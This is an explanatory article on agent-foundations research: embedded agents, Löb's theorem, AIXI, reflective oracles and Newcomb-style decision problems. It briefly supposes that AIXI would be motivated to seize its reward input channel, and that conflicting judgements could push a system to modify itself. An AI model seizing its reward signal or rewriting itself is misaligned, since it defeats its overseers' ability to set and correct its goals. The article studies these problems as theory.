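# Self-reference, logical uncertainty and counterfactual reasoning in early designs for aligned AI

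## Agents that are part of the world they reason about

Agent foundations is a branch of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. It uses logic, probability and decision theory to study idealised reasoners. Its main subject is the embedded agent, which is a physical part of the world it reasons about, is smaller than that world, and can be changed by it. Textbook theories of rational choice, by contrast, mostly describe a decision-maker that looks at a problem from outside and knows every logical consequence of what it knows.

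From about 2009 to 2018, a small group of researchers tried to write down how an ideal embedded agent would reason. Most of them worked at or near the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. They included MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Benya Fallenstein, Patrick LaVictoire, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski. Others, such as the computer engineer Wei Dai, contributed from outside, largely through the web forum LessWrong. The group was thinking about future AI systems more capable than people, which would redesign themselves or build their own replacements. They wanted to describe precisely an agent that would keep its intended goal through these changes.

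### The programme and its agendas

In December 2014, MIRI published its research plan, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein. They asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues its goals, how to specify goals worth pursuing, and how to ensure that the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes. They thought the first question offered the most problems that anyone could make progress on at the time.

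Soares and Fallenstein began their case for theory with an experiment from 2002. Two engineers, Bird and Layzell, used a genetic algorithm (a search that breeds and selects candidate designs) to make an oscillator. The algorithm turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. It would never have found this trick on a simulated board that had only the features that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about how a powerful search will behave in the real world, and that the designer also needs to understand exactly what problem the system is solving.

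The MIRI researchers compared this understanding with the early theory of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves and replies. No computer can finish that search, but programmers need the idea of the tree to explain why a practical shortcut should work. The researchers wanted the equivalent of Shannon's tree for agents in general.

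MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers on subjects including decision theory, reasoning under logical uncertainty, self-improving agents and corrigibility (an agent's readiness to let its makers correct it or shut it down). In July 2016 MIRI added a second agenda, on systems that resemble present-day machine learning, and according to its *New paper* (2016), the team split its time about evenly between the two. In autumn 2018, Demski and Garrabrant recast the older agenda as the problem of "embedded agency". Work under the name "agent foundations" has continued since, much of it outside MIRI. The index of posts at LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* includes Demski's August 2024 notice that he was leaving MIRI and the announcement of a 2026 meeting at Carnegie Mellon University.

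### Beliefs, a goal and a rule for choosing

An agent design in this literature has three parts: beliefs, a goal and a decision rule. The beliefs assign probabilities to the ways the world might be. The goal is a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. The decision rule uses both to choose an action. The standard rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

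Take a delivery robot that can drive a short road over a hill or a long road around it. Arriving by the short road is worth 10 points and arriving by the long road, somewhat late, is worth 6. If there is ice on the hill, the robot crashes there, at a cost of 50 points. The robot puts the chance of ice at 10 per cent. The short road then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, the long road has 6, and the robot drives around. At a 5 per cent chance of ice the short road would come to 7 and the robot would take the hill. In general,

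EU(a) = sum over all outcomes o of P(o | a) × U(o),

where P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o given that the agent takes action a.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argues that this formula does not fully specify good decision-making, even for an agent with unlimited time to calculate. To use the formula, the agent must know what would happen if it took each action, including those it will not take, and the formula gives no method for working that out.

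### Alexei and Emmy

People overlook the gap because they usually imagine the agent outside its problem. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, a character who is playing a video game. He affects the game only through the controller and observes it only through the screen, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to pictures. He can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, is likewise outside the world it reasons about.

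Emmy is part of the environment she is trying to improve, so her own decision is one of the facts about it. Unlike someone playing a video game, she has no controller or screen between her and that environment. She is smaller than the environment and cannot store an accurate model of it. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything else, so she can study herself, alter herself and break.

Emmy's position causes three problems that Alexei doesn't have. One is self-reference. A complete model of her world would have to contain a complete model of Emmy, including the model in her head, and she has no room for it. Even with unlimited room, an agent can be unable to predict correctly if its predictions affect what it predicts. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who has to map the final route of a road still under construction, when the builders will look at the map and build the road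 differently to prove it wrong. Any map this person draws will be false.

Another problem is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that logic or computation already determines. Soares and Fallenstein describe a black box containing a complicated machine that takes in a ball and drops it into one of two chutes. Ordinary probability theory works well for a person who doesn't know which machine is in the box. But a person may know exactly how the machine works and still be unable to say where the ball will come out, because working it out takes too long. Probability theory can't represent this second kind of uncertainty, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1 and so assumes that a reasoner who knows the machine also knows the chute. This assumption is called logical omniscience. It also implies that someone who gives even odds on whether some uncomputed digit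 of pi is even has made a mistake, since the digit's value follows from the definition of pi. The assumption is harmless for Alexei, who can think every game through to its end, but not for Emmy, who has to act before she has finished calculating.

The remaining problem is counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened if something had been different. Emmy will take only one action, but to choose it well she must compare it with actions she never takes. The action she does take is itself a fact about the world she is reasoning about.

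### The action the agent knows it will not take

Suppose that the delivery robot can read its own program. It runs through the sums above, sees that a program like its own picks the long road, and becomes certain that it will do so. Now P(short road) = 0. The probability of "crash and short road" cannot be larger than that of "short road" alone, so it is 0 as well. The definition of conditional probability then gives

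P(crash | short road) = P(crash and short road) / P(short road) = 0/0,

which has no value. The robot rejected the hill because that road was worth only 4 points, and once it knows that it has rejected the hill, it can no longer calculate the 4.

If no real machine is ever quite certain of what it will do, it can condition on any action without dividing by zero, but the results can still be misleading. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein consider an agent that would take the best action only if a cosmic ray disturbed its circuits. Given that it takes this action, it has probably been damaged and would pay a lot to have itself reset, so the action looks bad. The conditional probability is correct, but it reflects what could have caused the action, and the agent needs to know what the action would cause.

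Many decision theorists therefore prefer causal counterfactuals, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl made precise. To evaluate an action, one draws the world as a network of causes and effects, disconnects the node for the agent's action from its causes, sets it to the action in question and works out the effects. This works for the robot, because the probability of ice stays the same and the result is 4 again.

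The causal method works less well when the world contains another copy of the agent. Suppose two identical deterministic programs play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Neither program can affect the other, so the causal method holds the copy's choice fixed. If the copy cooperates with probability p, the expected score is 2p for cooperating and 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1 for defecting, so the method recommends defection for any p. But two runs of the same program on the same input must give the same output, so this comparison includes impossible outcomes. Soares and Fallenstein would instead vary the algorithm's output everywhere it runs at once. Then both get 2 or both get 1, so the program should cooperate. Many philosophers, however, hold that defection is rational even against a perfect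 copy, because nothing one player does can change the other's move.

An ordinary counterfactual changes a physical fact, such as the weather, and keeps logic and mathematics as they are. A logical counterfactual, or counterlogical, supposes that a logically false statement is true. A program's output on a given input is a mathematical fact, so "this program cooperates", said of a program that defects, is false in the same way as "1 + 2 = 5". In standard logic such a statement implies every other statement, so asking what follows from it gives no guidance. It is also unclear which other programs' outputs should change under the supposition. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein asked how to treat an opponent that runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or one that makes the same choice only 98 per cent of the time, but they had no general answer.

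### Programs that contain their own description

To study these problems in a clean setting, the MIRI researchers often modelled an agent as a program that searches for proofs about the consequences of its actions, though nobody expected a real AI to work like that. LaVictoire, who wrote *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* in 2015 for readers puzzled by the logic, defended starting with formal systems because they are easier to prove theorems about. He expected many of the phenomena to still occur once randomness and limits on computing time were added.

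The usual formal system is Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of the whole numbers. It has axioms for zero, adding one, addition, multiplication, and proof by induction. Because numbers can encode texts, PA can also express statements about programs, such as that a certain program halts and outputs 10. It can express statements about its own proofs too, since a proof is a finite text and checking it is mechanical. The symbol □P abbreviates the sentence of arithmetic that encodes "there is a PA proof of P". Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, stresses the difference between "PA proves P", which is a statement people make about PA from outside, and □P, which is a sentence inside PA that PA may or may not prove.

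A program that reasons about itself also needs access to its own text, and it may seem that no text could contain a complete copy of itself with anything to spare. The way around this is quining, after the philosopher W. V. Quine: the program contains a recipe which, when carried out, produces the full program, recipe included. An English version is

Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

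Some instructions produce a copy of themselves when followed. A program can use the same device to construct its own source code and search for proofs about it. Sentences of arithmetic can also refer to themselves. By the diagonal lemma, for any property that Peano arithmetic (PA) can express, there is a sentence S for which PA proves "S is true if and only if S has that property".

Self-reference of this sort limits what PA can prove. Suppose a program called Contrary searches through all PA proofs and presses a button if it finds a proof of "Contrary never presses the button". If it found one, PA would be inconsistent, because PA could also prove, from the steps of the finished run, that Contrary pressed the button. So if PA is consistent, Contrary never presses the button and PA cannot prove that it never does. This is a form of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem of 1931, by which some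 true sentences have no proof in the system.

The second incompleteness theorem follows because the argument just given can be formalized in PA. PA therefore proves "if PA is consistent, Contrary never presses". If PA also proved "PA is consistent", it would prove "Contrary never presses", which a consistent PA cannot do. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency. The same holds for any consistent formal system at least as strong as PA whose axioms a computer could list.

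### Löb's theorem

Most mathematicians trust PA, and would happily say of any P that if PA proves it, it is true. One might hope that PA could at least prove this about particular sentences, even if it cannot prove that it is consistent. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed how little there is to hope for:

If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

PA can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for a P that it can prove anyway. *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* (Yudkowsky, 2020) gives the example of Goldbach's conjecture, the unproven claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a mathematician proved inside PA that "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true", Löb's theorem would yield a proof of the conjecture itself. Similarly, if PA could prove "if 1 + 2 = 5 is provable, then 1 + 2 = 5", it would prove that 1 + 2 = 5. Since PA refutes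 that equation, the conditional amounts to "1 + 2 = 5 is not provable", which means that PA is consistent. Gödel's second theorem, that PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, is therefore a special case of Löb's theorem.

The proof uses three facts about provability, which Löb isolated in the same paper. If PA proves A, then PA proves □A. PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B), which means it proves that its own proofs can be chained together. PA also proves □A → □□A. Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* sets out the following version of the argument.

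1. Assume that PA proves □P → P. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence S for which PA proves S ↔ (□S → P). In words, S amounts to "if I am provable, then P".
2. PA proves S → (□S → P), so it also proves that this implication is provable. Chaining gives □S → (□□S → □P).
3. Since □S → □□S, the middle condition is free, and PA proves □S → □P.
4. By the assumption, □P → P. Therefore PA proves □S → P.
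5. But □S → P is just what S amounts to, so PA proves S.
6. Hence PA proves □S, and by step 4 it proves P.

S resembles an old joke, the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists", which seems to prove that Santa Claus exists. The joke is a paradox because it refers to truth, whereas S refers to provability and, as Yudkowsky points out, is harmless. Deriving Santa Claus's existence from S would require step 4, which depends on the assumption that provability implies truth. PA does not provide that assumption. Arbital explains that the axioms of PA do not exclude "non-standard" numbers larger than all the ordinary ones, and such a number could count as the code of a "proof" with infinitely many steps.

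Because of the theorem, an agent that relies on proofs cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. This makes it hard for the agent to trust and approve a successor that reasons in the same way.

Löb's theorem can also be used to show that a sentence is provable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* traces the theorem to a question Leon Henkin asked in 1952, whether sentences that assert their own provability are provable. The corresponding program is the opposite of Contrary, and we can call it Compliant. It searches through all PA proofs and presses the button if it finds a proof of the sentence P, "Compliant presses the button". If there is no such proof, it searches forever. PA proves that if a proof of P exists, the search will reach it and Compliant will press the button, which is □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves P, so Compliant finds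 a proof and presses the button, whether or not pressing it is a good idea.

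## AIXI, an ideal agent that cannot model itself

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as an exact definition of an ideal agent that starts out not knowing its environment and learns from experience. Demski and Garrabrant write that, because of AIXI, they feel they understand how Alexei, the video-game player, works, and that they want to understand Emmy in the same way.

### The equation

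AIXI deals with its environment in steps. At each step it sends out an action a and gets back an observation o and a reward r, which is a number. If the present step is k and the last one is m, AIXI takes the action

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)),

where the sum over q covers every program for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Each program q is a hypothesis about the environment. Given the actions, it prints the observations and rewards that would follow. Its length in bits is ℓ(q), and its weight is 2^(−ℓ(q)), the chance of writing q by tossing a coin for every bit. A 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit program about one in a million. These weights make up the Solomonoff prior, which favours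 simple environments because they have short programs.

AIXI learns through the condition on q. The actions, observations and rewards before step k have already happened, so any program that would have printed something else drops out of the sum. The square bracket adds up the rewards still to come. Each Σ over observations and rewards averages over what the environment might send, and each "max" picks the best action at that later step, given what AIXI will have seen by then. "Arg max" means the action that achieves the maximum.

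Suppose AIXI has two buttons and two rounds left, and only three programs fit its history so far.

| Program | Length | Weight | Left button pays | Right button pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 4 in each round | 0 in each round |
| B | 3 bits | 1/8 | 4 in each round | 9 in each round |
| C | 4 bits | 1/16 | 4 in each round | 9 in round one, 0 in round two |

The weights are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, so the programs have probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The formula omits the division by the total, which does not affect the ranking of the actions. If round one were the only round, AIXI would press left, because 4 is more than 9 × 3/7 ≈ 3.9.

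With two rounds, AIXI also has to consider what it could learn. All three programs give a reward of 4 for the left button, so AIXI would learn nothing from pressing it. It would press left again in round two, for a total of 8. If it presses right and gets 0, only A remains possible, and it presses left next, for a total of 4. If it gets 9, A is ruled out, and B and C have probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Pressing right again is then worth 9 × 2/3 = 6, so the expected total is 15. The expected total for pressing right first is therefore 4/7 × 4 + 3/7 × 15 ≈ 8.7. This is more than 8, so AIXI explores by pressing right, even though its formula has no separate term that rewards exploration.

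### Why no hypothesis contains AIXI

The real sum includes infinitely many programs. Some run forever without printing the next observation, and no general method can tell these from programs that are merely slow. AIXI is therefore uncomputable, meaning that no program can calculate its choices exactly, although programs can approximate them. But AIXI's hypotheses are all programs, so none of them describes a world that contains AIXI.

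This mismatch is unavoidable, because a predictor that can learn every computable environment cannot itself be computable. For any computable method of predicting the next bit of a sequence, there is a program that runs the method on the program's own output so far and then prints the bit that is less likely according to the method. This program is also computable, and the method is wrong about every bit the program prints.

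Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI defines rationality only for an agent much bigger than the world it has to learn about. They call such agents "dualistic" because the agent and the environment are made of different stuff. This objection is separate from the fact that nobody can run AIXI, just as nobody can run Shannon's ideal chess player.

In statistics, realizability is the assumption that the prior gives the true environment nonzero probability. AIXI can predict fairly well without it. The prior gives any sequence of observations at least 2^(−ℓ(q)) times the probability that program q gives it, so over any stretch of time AIXI's predictions are at most ℓ(q) bits worse than those of q, whatever the true environment is. Without realizability, though, the agent's beliefs may swing between hypotheses forever, its probabilities may be badly calibrated, and it may misjudge what causes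 what. The optimality results for AIXI's actions that Demski and Garrabrant reviewed in 2019 all assumed realizability.

### The anvil problem

In the anvil problem, AIXI controls a robot that can cut the rope holding an anvil above the computer that runs AIXI. One of AIXI's programs may fully describe the anvil, the computer and the fall, and print blank observations and zero rewards after the anvil lands. But nothing in the program identifies this computer as AIXI. The "max" for each later step is outside every program, so in all its calculations AIXI keeps choosing actions even then. It therefore cannot represent the destruction of its hardware as the end of its choosing.

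Experience doesn't correct the mistake, because after the one informative experiment there is no agent left to learn from it. The makers could give a low reward whenever the robot goes near the rope, and AIXI would then avoid the rope as it avoids a button that pays nothing. Whether it also avoided fires and power cuts would depend on which short programs fitted those rewards. (Since its goal is a number that arrives on an input channel, AIXI would also have a motive to seize that channel, which is a separate difficulty about defining goals.)

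Demski and Garrabrant discuss two attempts to treat the agent as part of its world. In 2012 Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed judging an agent as part of the environment, running on the environment's own hardware. Their definition relies on a very intelligent designer outside the world who selects the agent to place in it, and an embedded agent cannot occupy that position. The other idea is to give the agent introspective knowledge of itself, hypotheses about the physical universe, and a "bridging hypothesis" that connects the two. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that this is the right structure and remark that it is not how we imagine babies learning.

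### Matching pennies

Other agents cause a further difficulty. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Matcher wins a dollar if the coins agree, and Mismatcher wins if they differ. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) suppose that both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and that each knows the other's source code.

If Matcher is going to show heads, Mismatcher can work this out and will show tails. But Matcher can work that out too, and will show tails instead. No pair of moves is consistent, because one player would always have chosen differently. This is a version of the liar paradox, the sentence "This sentence is not true", which is true if and only if it is false. If the players tried to predict each other by running each other's code, each run would start another inside it, and neither program would ever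 finish.

More computing power doesn't help. In the theory of computation, a halting oracle is an imaginary device that determines whether any given program ever halts, which no program can do. A machine with this oracle can predict every ordinary program, but in general it can't predict another machine that has the same oracle. A stronger oracle would answer questions about those machines, but not about machines that use the stronger oracle, and the same problem recurs at every level.

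Game theory avoids the contradiction by letting the players randomise. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to show heads with probability 1/2. But the theory gets this result by listing the players separately from the rest of the world and treating them differently. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted an agent that could treat another player as an ordinary part of its environment, like a rock or a cloud.

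### An oracle that can answer questions about itself

Their solution is the reflective oracle. A query to it consists of a number p and a machine M, which may toss coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle answers 1 if the probability that M outputs 1 is greater than p, and 0 if it is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, and it may choose between them at random with any odds.

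A liar machine queries the oracle about itself with p = 1/2 and outputs the opposite of the answer. Let x be the probability that it outputs 1. If x were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 1, so the machine would always output 0 and x would be 0. If x were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 0, so the machine would always output 1 and x would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so x must be 1/2. At that value the oracle may answer by tossing a fair coin, which makes the machine output 1 half of the time.

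The contradiction would return if the oracle always had to give a definite answer. Its answer would jump from 0 to 1 as x passed 1/2, the machine's output would jump the other way, and no value of x would be consistent with both. An oracle that can randomise at the threshold can answer 1 with any probability between 0 and 1, so a consistent value exists. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that a single oracle can meet these conditions for all machines at once.

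An agent with two actions needs only one query to make its choice. For Matcher, let u(heads) and u(tails) be the expected winnings from each action. It builds a machine that outputs 1 with probability

(u(heads) − u(tails) + 1) / 2

and asks the oracle whether this is more than 1/2, which is the same as asking whether heads is better. It then plays heads if the answer is 1 and tails if it is 0. Mismatcher does the same with its own winnings.

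Let s be the probability that Matcher shows heads, and t the probability that Mismatcher does. Matcher wins with probability t if it shows heads and 1 − t if it shows tails, so its machine outputs 1 with probability t. Mismatcher's machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − s. If t were above 1/2, Matcher would always show heads, so Mismatcher would always show tails and t would be 0. If t were below 1/2, Matcher would always show tails, so Mismatcher would always show heads and t would be 1. So t = 1/2, and similar reasoning gives s = 1/2. The players reach the Nash equilibrium, and their randomness comes from the oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle produces it.

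The oracle removes the paradox of prediction but does not solve the problem of counterfactuals. These agents use causal decision theory, and their designers supply the function that gives the result of each action. Two copies would therefore still defect against each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### A grain of truth

The players in *Reflective Oracles* know what game they are in and who is playing, but an agent like AIXI has to learn these things. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who learn each other's strategies in an infinitely repeated game. They proved that play approaches a Nash equilibrium if each player starts by giving some positive probability to the strategies the others really use, and acts optimally on its beliefs. They called the condition on starting beliefs a grain of truth, and it is realizability applied to other players.

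*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) shows that the condition is hard to meet, using a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and will then always defect. The best reply to any mixture of these strategies is another strategy of the same type, so two such players have a grain of truth. If the players also consider tit for tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move, the best reply is no longer among the strategies they consider. Adding more possible opponents usually makes the best reply more complicated, and that reply is again not among the strategies considered. Two AIXIs interacting with each other are an extreme case, because each considers only computable environments and the other is uncomputable.

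Leike and colleagues replaced AIXI's list of programs with a list of all probabilistic machines that can consult one fixed reflective oracle. As in AIXI, they could weight each machine by 2^(-K), where K is the length of its shortest description. If a machine sometimes fails to halt, the oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible outputs, so the endless loops that made AIXI uncomputable are no longer a problem. They then proved that the best policy under this prior also runs on a machine with the oracle, so the list includes environments that contain another agent of the same kind. The proof assumes rewards between 0 and 1, finitely many actions and observations, and computable discounting of future rewards.

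No program can compute the oracle, but one of the possible reflective oracles is limit-computable, which means that a program can print guesses at each answer that converge on the right one, though nobody can tell how close the current guess is. The program searches through finite tables of approximate answers, extends and refines any table that obeys the oracle's rules so far, and backtracks when it reaches a dead end.

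A grain of truth is not enough for good play if the agents don't know the game. Leike and colleagues describe a Matcher that repeats heads, heads, tails forever, against a Mismatcher that always shows heads. Mismatcher wins only a third of the rounds and could easily do better. But its prior assigns a very high probability to receiving zero reward forever if it changes its behaviour at all. Winning a third of the rounds is better than that, so it never experiments and never finds out that the prior is wrong. Matcher has a similar prior about its own sequence.

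The remedy is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then picks again. If all the agents in a computable multi-agent environment do this, the probability that each is playing within a small margin ε of its best response tends to 1. This result covers only situations that come up, because the agents may never learn how others would have behaved in situations they avoid.

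Kalai and Lehrer's theorem covers purely Bayesian players, not agents that use Thompson sampling, and the 2016 paper did not fully prove that the theorem applies. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) supplies the proof. It combines all the policies that run with the oracle into one mixture, shows that the mixture is itself such a policy, and uses it as each player's belief about the others. In an infinitely repeated game with known, computable payoffs, purely Bayesian players then come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care little about future rounds end up showing heads about half the time.

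Earlier theorems by John Nachbar had seemed to rule this out. They assume that for every randomising policy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the randomising policy gives at least some minimum probability. The class of policies with the oracle does not meet this assumption. It includes a policy that, in round t, asks the oracle about machine number t on its list and does the opposite of the answer. Every deterministic policy in the class has a number on the list, and in the round with that number it takes an action to which the contrary policy gives zero probability.

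The main weakness is that every player must consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for people or machines that have nothing to do with one another. They speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of one mind. The assumption is easier to accept when an agent uses a single oracle to model both itself and its environment.

### Agents that predict themselves

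AIXI plans as if it will take the best action at every later step. Self-AIXI, which Catt and co-authors proposed in 2023, instead predicts its own later actions. It keeps a weighted mixture of possible policies, updates the weights based on its past actions, and uses the mixture's predictions in place of every "max" in AIXI's formula except the one for the present action.

This can change its choice in the two-button example. Suppose Self-AIXI expects to press each button with probability 1/2 in round two, whatever it sees in round one. Starting with the right button then has an expected total of 50/7 ≈ 7.1, and starting with the left has 51/7 ≈ 7.3, so it presses left. AIXI explored because it assumed it would make good use of what it learned, which Self-AIXI does not yet expect of itself.

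The 2023 paper argued that Self-AIXI's behaviour nevertheless converges to AIXI's. Wyeth and colleagues say the argument has gaps. It assumes that Self-AIXI's real policy is among the policies it considers, a "grain of truth" about itself, but gives no class of policies for which this holds. Wyeth and colleagues construct such a class with reflective oracles. They do not address another technical condition, which nobody had shown to hold for any combination of policies and environments. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) instead has Self-AIXI choose a random action with a small fixed probability. Its choices then eventually come within a small margin of optimal, and the proof needs no such special assumptions. However, the agent must keep experimenting forever, even where a single wrong action does permanent damage.

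Self-AIXI still models itself separately from its environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines the two models. Each hypothesis of its agent is a "universe" that produces both the agent's actions and everything it observes, so an action can be evidence about the rest of the world. This matters when the world contains similar agents. If a policy takes 100 bits to describe, a universe with two unrelated policies needs about 200 bits for them. A universe with two copies of one policy may need only 110, and the prior then gives it 2^90 times the weight. An agent with this prior will tend to expect similar agents to act as it does. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy, it cooperates because it expects the copy to cooperate if it does.

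Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents, if they have a grain of truth, converge to an approximate "subjective embedded equilibrium". In such an equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices are linked to those of other agents. Reflective oracles again supply the grain of truth, for a class of hypotheses that includes every computable universe.

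The agent cooperates because it treats its choice as evidence, as in evidential decision theory. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, this kind of evidence misled an agent that would take the best action only if a cosmic ray had damaged it. The anvil problem may also partly remain, because a hypothesis can correctly predict a stream of actions and observations without identifying the hardware that produces the actions.

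Reflective oracles let an agent consider worlds that contain agents like itself, but they don't make it smaller than its world. Demski and Garrabrant point out that agents built on these oracles still need unlimited computing power and logical omniscience.

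## Counterfactual mugging and updateless decision theory

Two copies of a program make the same choice even though neither affects the other. A reliable prediction of an agent's choice is linked to that choice in a similar way. Decision theorists have argued about how to treat such links since 1969, when the philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem.

### Newcomb's problem

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which an agent may take two boxes or only box B. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000, while box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already filled the boxes. She put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box.

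Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what the world is probably like, given that the agent takes it. Taking only box B is strong evidence that the box is full, so the expected winnings are

only B: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000
both boxes: 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000

and the agent should leave the $1,000 behind.

Causal decision theory also maximises expected utility, but it counts only an act's causal influence on its outcomes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains. The agent cannot change what is in box B. If the box is full with probability p, taking it alone is worth 1,000,000p and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so taking both is better for any p. The predictor foresees this reasoning, so causal decision theorists usually get only $1,000. Many of them accept this and reply that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational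 people.

Evidential decision theory does worse in the smoking lesion problem. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. An agent who would enjoy smoking has no reason to abstain, since abstaining cannot remove the lesion. The standard evidential theory still tells her to abstain, because smoking would be bad news about her health. (Some refined versions let her smoke, but they also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.)

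Yudkowsky and Soares separate the two problems by imagining that a causal decision theorist can sign binding contracts in advance. She would sign a contract to take only box B if it took effect before the prediction, because it would cause the predictor to fill the box, but she would refuse a contract not to smoke, because it would not improve her health. Causal decision theory therefore recommends committing in advance to a choice that it later rejects. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, an article in LessWrong's wiki, this matters for AI because a system whose earlier and later judgements conflict has a motive to modify itself, and self-modification is risky.

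Causal and evidential decision theory both fail in a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and offers her a lift to the city for $1,000, payable when they arrive. The driver can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Once she is in the city, the traveller gains nothing by paying, so causal decision theory advises against it. Evidential decision theory does too, because she already knows that she has been rescued. If she can foresee that she won't pay, she can't honestly promise to, and the driver leaves her behind.

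### A coin that has already landed

In *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), the LessWrong contributor Vladimir Nesov described a case in which an agent is asked to pay for a benefit it knows it will never get. He set the payment at $100 and the prize at $10,000. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses smaller stakes. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people perfectly and never lies, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads, and Omega asks for the $10.

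Before the toss, the two policies have these values:

pay on heads: ½ × (−10) + ½ × 100 = 45
refuse on heads: ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0

After the toss, paying is worth −10 and refusing is worth 0. A causal decision theorist refuses because paying would only lose her $10. An evidential decision theorist also refuses, because she knows the coin landed heads and no longer counts the tails case. Either would have agreed to pay if asked before the toss, but Nesov specified that the agent hears of the game only afterwards and will never meet Omega again. The agent therefore cannot sign a contract in advance or gain from a reputation for paying.

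One commenter on Nesov's post imagined a rival, No-mega, that rewards people who would refuse Omega. If the agent meets No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, and No-mega also pays $100, a policy of paying Omega is worth 45(1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth 100p. Paying is better if p is below 9/29, or about 31 per cent. The case for paying depends on which predictors the agent thought it might meet, but an agent that has met Omega need not give No-mega equal weight.

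Whether the agent should pay also depends on the coin's bias. If heads has probability q, the policy of paying is worth −10q + 100(1 − q) = 100 − 110q, which is positive when q is below 10/11. Demski and colleagues suppose that the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and that Omega first shows the agent some practice tosses. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing those same tosses, the agent should estimate q from them and pay if the estimate is below 10/11.

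Omega could instead make the chance of the $100 equal to the agent's overall probability of paying, averaged over all the practice tosses it might have seen. Then the agent should always pay. Suppose a particular run of practice tosses had a prior probability of 1 per cent. Paying after that run costs at most 10 cents on average. It also raises the chance of the $100 on tails by 1 percentage point, which is worth 50 cents because tails has a prior probability of ½. The agent should let the practice tosses affect its decision only if Omega's prediction also takes them into account.

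A card game in *Embedded Agency* has the same structure but no perfect predictor. Alice receives a high or a low card at random and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's own payments are set so that he does best by stating his true belief, and he is good at working out how Alice thinks.

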